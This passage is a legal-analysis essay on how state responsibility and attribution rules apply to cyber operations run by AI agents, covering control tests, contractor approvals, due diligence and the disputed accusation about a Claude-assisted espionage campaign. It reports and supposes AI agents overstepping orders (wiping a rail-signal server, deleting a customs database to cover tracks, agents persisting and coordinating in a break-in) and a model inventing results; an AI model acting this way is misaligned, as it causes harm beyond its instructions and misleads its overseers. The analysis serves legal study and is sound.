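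The appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal thought this too demanding for organised armed groups. In 1999, in the case of the Bosnian Serb politician Duško Tadić, it required only "overall control". A state has overall control if it supports a group, for example with money or equipment, and helps plan or coordinate the group's activities. The state does not have to order each act. The tribunal needed the test to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which determined the rules that applied to Tadić.

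The ICJ rejected overall control as a test of attribution in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It asked whether the Bosnian Serb forces that committed the genocide at Srebrenica had depended so completely on Serbia that they were in effect one of its organs, or whether Serbia had instructed or effectively controlled them. Bosnia had to prove instruction or effective control for each operation in which the violations occurred, and general influence over the forces was not enough. The court found that the genocide was not Serbia's act, but that Serbia had broken a separate duty to prevent it.

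The Tallinn Manual applies the effective control test to private hackers. Chen and colleagues repeat its example of a state that secretly hires a software company to hide malicious code in a popular program, oversees the production and makes sure the program reaches its targets. Under this test, the state must control the operation from start to finish and keep the power to make it fail. Chen and colleagues think the overall control test might suit cyber operations better, since states often work through deniable groups, but they think it is too early to call that test the law. Many groups of hackers would also be too loosely organised to meet the overall control test.

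The second edition of the *Tallinn Manual*, published in 2017, still seems to be the newest. NATO's cyber defence centre, the CCDCOE, began work on a third edition in 2021 and has asked experts to contribute, but its *Tallinn Manual* page lists nothing later than 2017. The Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026) also uses the second edition. The institute, at the US military academy West Point, is preparing a separate manual on AI in warfare, which should take until 2027. According to NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop* (2026), a panel at a Singapore meeting for that project discussed responsibility for AI-enabled weapons without resolving it.

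### A military unit's agent exceeds its orders

Suppose an army unit tells its AI agents to copy files from a foreign transport ministry without changing anything. One agent wipes a server to hide the theft. Railway signals depend on that server, so trains stop for a day.

The unit is a state organ, so the wiping is the state's act even though nobody approved it and the orders forbade it. In the classic precedent, two Mexican officers shot Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman, after failing to extort money from him. In 1929 a claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means the army had given them. Spain had defended this rule in 1898, arguing that victims could rarely prove whether an official was following orders. That argument is even stronger when the orders are in a prompt the victim will never see.

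The railway would have the same claim whether the unit had approved one step or 300. It may not need to rely on Article 7, because the agent is equipment and the soldiers who launched it were doing their jobs.

A state is not responsible for officials who act in a purely private capacity, such as a soldier who uses his unit's AI agents to steal cryptocurrency for himself. This exception could cover the soldier but hardly the agent, which has no private capacity. The state would have a better defence if foreign hackers had hijacked the agent. No international court seems to have ruled on an AI agent, but it would be odd to excuse a state because its software acted against instructions when the state would still be responsible if its soldiers had done so.

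*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, in Balsillie Papers, argues that attribution depends on identifiable human intent, which automated action makes harder to find. This is a problem for diplomacy, but less of one for these articles. Attribution under Article 4 depends on the capacity in which somebody acted. Intent matters only if the rule the state is accused of breaking requires it.

### A contractor's agent acts between approvals

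Whether a private company's acts count as a state's depends first on whether the company holds public authority. Chen and colleagues say that a law, an executive order or a contract can confer this authority, such as when a government hires a firm for national cyber defence. The companies that the US memorandum of August 2026 allows to hack criminals would probably qualify, because disabling criminals' computers is a form of policing. If so, the United States would be responsible for what the companies' AI agents did between approvals, even if the agents acted against instructions.

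A secret arrangement is harder to fit under Article 5 because there may be no law or contract to cite. Suppose an intelligence service secretly pays a company to copy a foreign port's shipping records. An officer approves, in turn, the target, the break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of files. Between the third and fourth approvals, an AI agent deletes a customs database to cover its tracks, and the port closes for a day. Under Article 8, whether the deletion counts as the state's act depends on what the officer approved and could do.

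| What the intelligence service did | Is the deletion the state's act? |
|---|---|
| Paid the company and approved nothing | Probably not |
| Approved "copy the records and leave no trace" | Probably, because deleting evidence was part of the job |
| Approved copying and did not mention deletion | Doubtful |
| Forbade deletion and had no view of the operation | Probably not |
| Forbade deletion, but watched live and could stop the agents | Probably, because it had effective control |

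Under the Commission's test, the doubtful case depends on whether the deletion was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Unlike closing a port, covering tracks is a normal part of spying. The last row follows from the Commission's view that a state with effective control is responsible for an act even if someone ignored a particular instruction.

The number of approvals matters mainly as evidence of control. Forty approvals of small technical steps, spread over the whole operation, would suggest that the officer who gave them was running it. But a single approval of "whatever it takes" could authorize more harm than all forty. The power to stop the agents may matter more than either kind of approval.

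The company could also argue that it never exceeded its instructions, since it launched the agents as the officer had asked and the agents deleted the database. This argument helps the port, because the conduct is exactly what the state ordered, and the remaining question is whether the state should answer for the deletion as a consequence. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) proposes examining such cases through causation. The state's conduct must have been necessary for the harm to happen, and the connection between them must also be direct and foreseeable enough. If the service knew that these agents tended to delete things, it would struggle to call the closure unforeseeable.

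The effective control test gives governments a bad incentive, because a service that reviews every step and can intervene is more likely to be held responsible for the result than one that funds the operation without supervising it. Even without supervision, the state is still responsible for each approval, because the officer is a state organ and the approval is itself a state act, as American support for the contras was. A port that could not prove that the deletion was the state's act could still complain about the break-in that the officer approved.

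### A state tolerates hackers who use agents

In a third case, a criminal group runs agents from an apartment in the capital. The police know about it and do nothing because the group attacks only foreigners. Chen and colleagues say that tolerating or sheltering hackers, or even giving them money or tools, is not enough for attribution under Article 8. Under Article 11, the state would make the attacks its own if it openly acknowledged and adopted them, but being pleased with the results does not count.

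The state may still have a duty, known as due diligence, to stop the group. In 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The Tallinn experts apply this rule to cyber operations with serious consequences and expect a state that knows of one to take feasible steps to end it. Britain and Israel, among others, have doubted that this duty is binding law in cyberspace yet. If it is, the state would be responsible for its own failure to act, not for the theft, much as Serbia was held responsible for failing to prevent the genocide.

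Agents make the duty harder to perform. An attack that lasts 34 hours, like the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate's, can end before many police forces get a warrant. It would be unfair to blame a state for missing the first such attack, but after repeated attacks the state could hardly claim that it didn't expect another.

The duty might also reach countries with no connection to the attackers. The European members of Chen's team think it covers operations that pass through a state's infrastructure. GTG-1002's agents depended on a model run by an American company, so a foreign victim could ask what the United States knew and when. Anthropic banned the accounts over about ten days. A government that had learned of the operation and let it continue would have been in a weaker position.

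### What investigators lose and gain

Investigators often identify a group by the tools it writes, the servers it rents, the hours it works and the mistakes it makes. In 2018 US prosecutors charged the North Korean programmer Park Jin Hyok over the attack on Sony Pictures and the WannaCry outbreak, partly because the hackers had reused email and social media accounts.

AI agents leave fewer of these clues. Anthropic found that GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source security-testing tools, which thousands of other people also use. The group's own software mostly connected those tools to Claude, and a victim might never see it. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* expects AI tools to rewrite their own code to get past defences, so two victims of the same group might find no code in common. The style of the commands may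 identify the model, but anyone can use the same model.

People who approve an operation's steps still leave traces in its timing. If agents work all night but always wait until morning in one time zone before breaking in, the delays suggest where the operators live. With four to six approvals per target, one victim would see too few pauses to learn much, but 30 victims who compared their records might see a pattern. A careful group could fake this pattern, and an operation with no approvals after launch would not leave one.

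Investigators sometimes misidentified attackers before AI agents too. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that imitated North Korean hackers, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military officers. Nick Carr, who ran Microsoft's cybercrime and ransomware intelligence team, says in Infosecurity Magazine that few organisations can reliably identify who is behind criminal operations.

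Investigators may gain a new source of evidence to set against these losses, because the company that runs the model can see the operators' messages, when they wrote them and which targets they named. Anthropic could connect about 30 targets, while each victim saw only its own network. Throughout the operation, Claude also kept files recording the services it had found, the passwords it had taken and the progress of each attack, so that one operator could take over from another.

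Anthropic's logs showed only what the group did with Claude, and Claude sometimes invented results. An account can also be registered under a false name and connect through another country, so the logs may be enough to prove what the account did but not who employed the person using it. If the attackers run a model on their own machines, no outside company will have logs of how they used it.

### The accusation against China

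Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group but did not explain how it had identified the hackers, as The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out. The day after publication, Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said he was not familiar with the report. He objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposed hacking.

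A security consultant quoted in The Stack complained that Anthropic's report lacked even an "attribution hint". According to the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise. Anthropic gave its indicators only to partners. The consultant's complaint was fair given the published evidence, but it does not show that the accusation was false.

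Others repeated the accusation without adding evidence. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) cited Anthropic's report in its letter inviting the company to testify, and described the group as sponsored by the Chinese state. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* refers more cautiously to a "likely China nexus" actor, a term that could cover anyone from a ministry's own staff to hackers who merely sell to it.

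"State-sponsored" is also vague in law. If the operators worked for the Ministry of State Security, the break-ins were China's acts under Article 4. If they worked for a contractor, someone would have to prove that the contractor was exercising public authority or acting on China's instructions or under its direction or control. If officials only bought some of the data afterwards, the break-ins would probably not be China's acts. Anthropic has not published enough for an outsider to tell which of these cases applies.

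Anthropic is also not a neutral witness. It has blocked users in mainland China since July 2024 and majority Chinese-controlled companies worldwide since September 2025. All About Industries' *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* reports that Anthropic admitted to covertly detecting whether Claude Code was running in a China-related environment, in a test that apparently began in March 2026. The test came too late to explain the 2025 attribution. But it shows that a provider can learn where its users are, and it gives China a reason to distrust what the provider says about them.

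Governments do not have to publish their evidence either. CCDCOE's *Attribution* lists several governments that see no legal duty to make or publicise an attribution, including those of Australia, France and Germany. The European members of Chen's team say that no particular standard of proof applies outside court, while the Chinese members want some minimum before a state takes countermeasures. The CCDCOE reports that most of the Tallinn experts thought a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country commits a wrongful act itself, even if its mistake was reasonable.

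A court would require stronger proof for graver charges. The ICJ required "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide. A claim about stolen files might need less, but the victim would still have to prove it. Some writers want the suspected state to prove its innocence when an attack comes from its networks, because that state has better access to the facts. Chen and colleagues find no such rule in current law.

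### Whether autonomy makes acts easier to deny

A government might hope that agents will let it deny an operation. How well this works depends on what it denies.

A state can deny involvement in an autonomous operation more easily when other groups use the same tools and the operation shows fewer of the human habits that investigators use to identify attackers. An autonomous operation also needs fewer people, any of whom might defect or leak documents, as someone did at the Chinese contractor i-Soon. But a government that rents a foreign company's model gives that company a record of the operation, so deniability is greatest for states that can run a good model themselves.

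A government can also admit that the agents were its own but deny that it chose what they did. This is a poor legal defence if a military unit ran the agents, because the act counts as the state's anyway. The state also could not easily plead *force majeure*, which excuses a breach when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control made compliance impossible. The plea fails if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk, and a government that releases an agent it cannot predict has probably done both.

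The same denial works better when a contractor runs the operation. If an agent acted between approvals and outside its instructions, the government may have a valid legal defence as well as a political excuse. Both Article 8 and ordinary politics therefore give it a reason to keep its approvals few and vague. States have long used criminals and "patriotic" hackers to make their involvement deniable, but agents let a small contractor do much more between approvals.

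### Whether a victim can tell an intended act from an accident

The railway in the first case has the same legal claim whether or not the army meant to stop the trains. Its government will still want to know whether the army meant to, because it may forgive an accident but expect a deliberate attack to happen again.

Victims usually infer intent from what the attackers chose. Stuxnet checked for a particular arrangement of equipment before doing any damage, which was strong evidence that its makers wanted to damage that equipment. A careful choice by an AI agent is weaker evidence of what the government running it wanted, because the agent may have made the choice itself. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face persisted for days and coordinated with each other, although nobody at OpenAI had wanted them to.

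A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose investigators begin by thinking that intent and accident are equally likely. They then find that the intruder singled out a server, shut it down and deleted the logs. If a is the share of intended attacks that look like this and b is the share of accidents that do, the probability of intent is

a / (a + b)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a is 0.6. If people did the hacking, accidents would rarely look so purposeful, so b might be 0.1, and the probability of intent would be about 86 percent. If agents make accidents look purposeful more often, raising b to 0.4, the probability would be only 60 percent.

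Other evidence is more reliable. If copies of the same agent wipe servers in a dozen countries, including some friendly to the attacker, the cause is more likely a flaw than a plan. Damage that always helps one government's negotiators is more likely to be planned. If the agents stop within minutes of the victim's complaint, they were probably under someone's control, though that person may not have wanted the damage.

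An agent built to work without outside contact might carry its instructions with it. If the victim recovered them and they included "do not alter any system", they would be better evidence of an accident than any ambassador's assurance. But a government that expected its agents to be caught could write the instructions to mislead the victim.

### Whether a state could show its approval records

The most direct evidence of an accident would be a record showing that officials approved the copying but nobody approved the wiping. There seems to be no public case of a government showing an adversary such a record for a cyber operation. Doing so would mean admitting to the break-in, and it might also reveal methods, other targets and the names of officers.

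Courts have not forced states to disclose secret records. In the 1949 case about mines in Albanian waters, the ICJ asked Britain for the naval orders for one voyage by its ships through those waters. Britain refused, citing secrecy, and the court did not hold the refusal against it. In the Bosnia case, Serbia produced minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out. Bosnia wanted the full text, which might have shown how much control Serbia had, but the court did not order Serbia to hand it over.

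An adversary could also steal the records. The Chinese members of Chen's team think that a state should not, in principle, base a public accusation on unlawfully obtained evidence. The European members think it may, but that it must answer separately for how it got the evidence. Stolen records might convince the victim's own government, but the accused state would call them forgeries.

Voluntary explanations have a mixed record. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States sent a senior diplomat to Beijing to explain the mistake, and China rejected the explanation as unconvincing. In March 2022 an Indian missile landed in Pakistan. India called it an accident and later dismissed three air force officers, but did not agree to the joint investigation Pakistan wanted. Pakistan remained dissatisfied but did not retaliate.

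Cryptography could make a record more believable. A state could compute a hash of each approval, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and deposit it at the time with a neutral country. The neutral country would learn almost nothing from the hash. If an operation went wrong, the state could show the adversary one approval and prove that nobody had written it afterwards. But the state could deposit several versions to choose the most convenient one later, so the hashes would have to form a single numbered sequence. Even then, nobody could prove that a general had not given a different order by telephone.

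The approval record would also be least trustworthy for contractors, where it matters most in law, because it might determine whether the state is responsible at all. The state has little legal reason to falsify a military unit's record, since the unit's acts are attributed to the state even if an approval is missing. A government that wanted to be believed might do better to give the victim a list of the machines its agents had entered and the accounts they had created, which the victim could check against its own logs.
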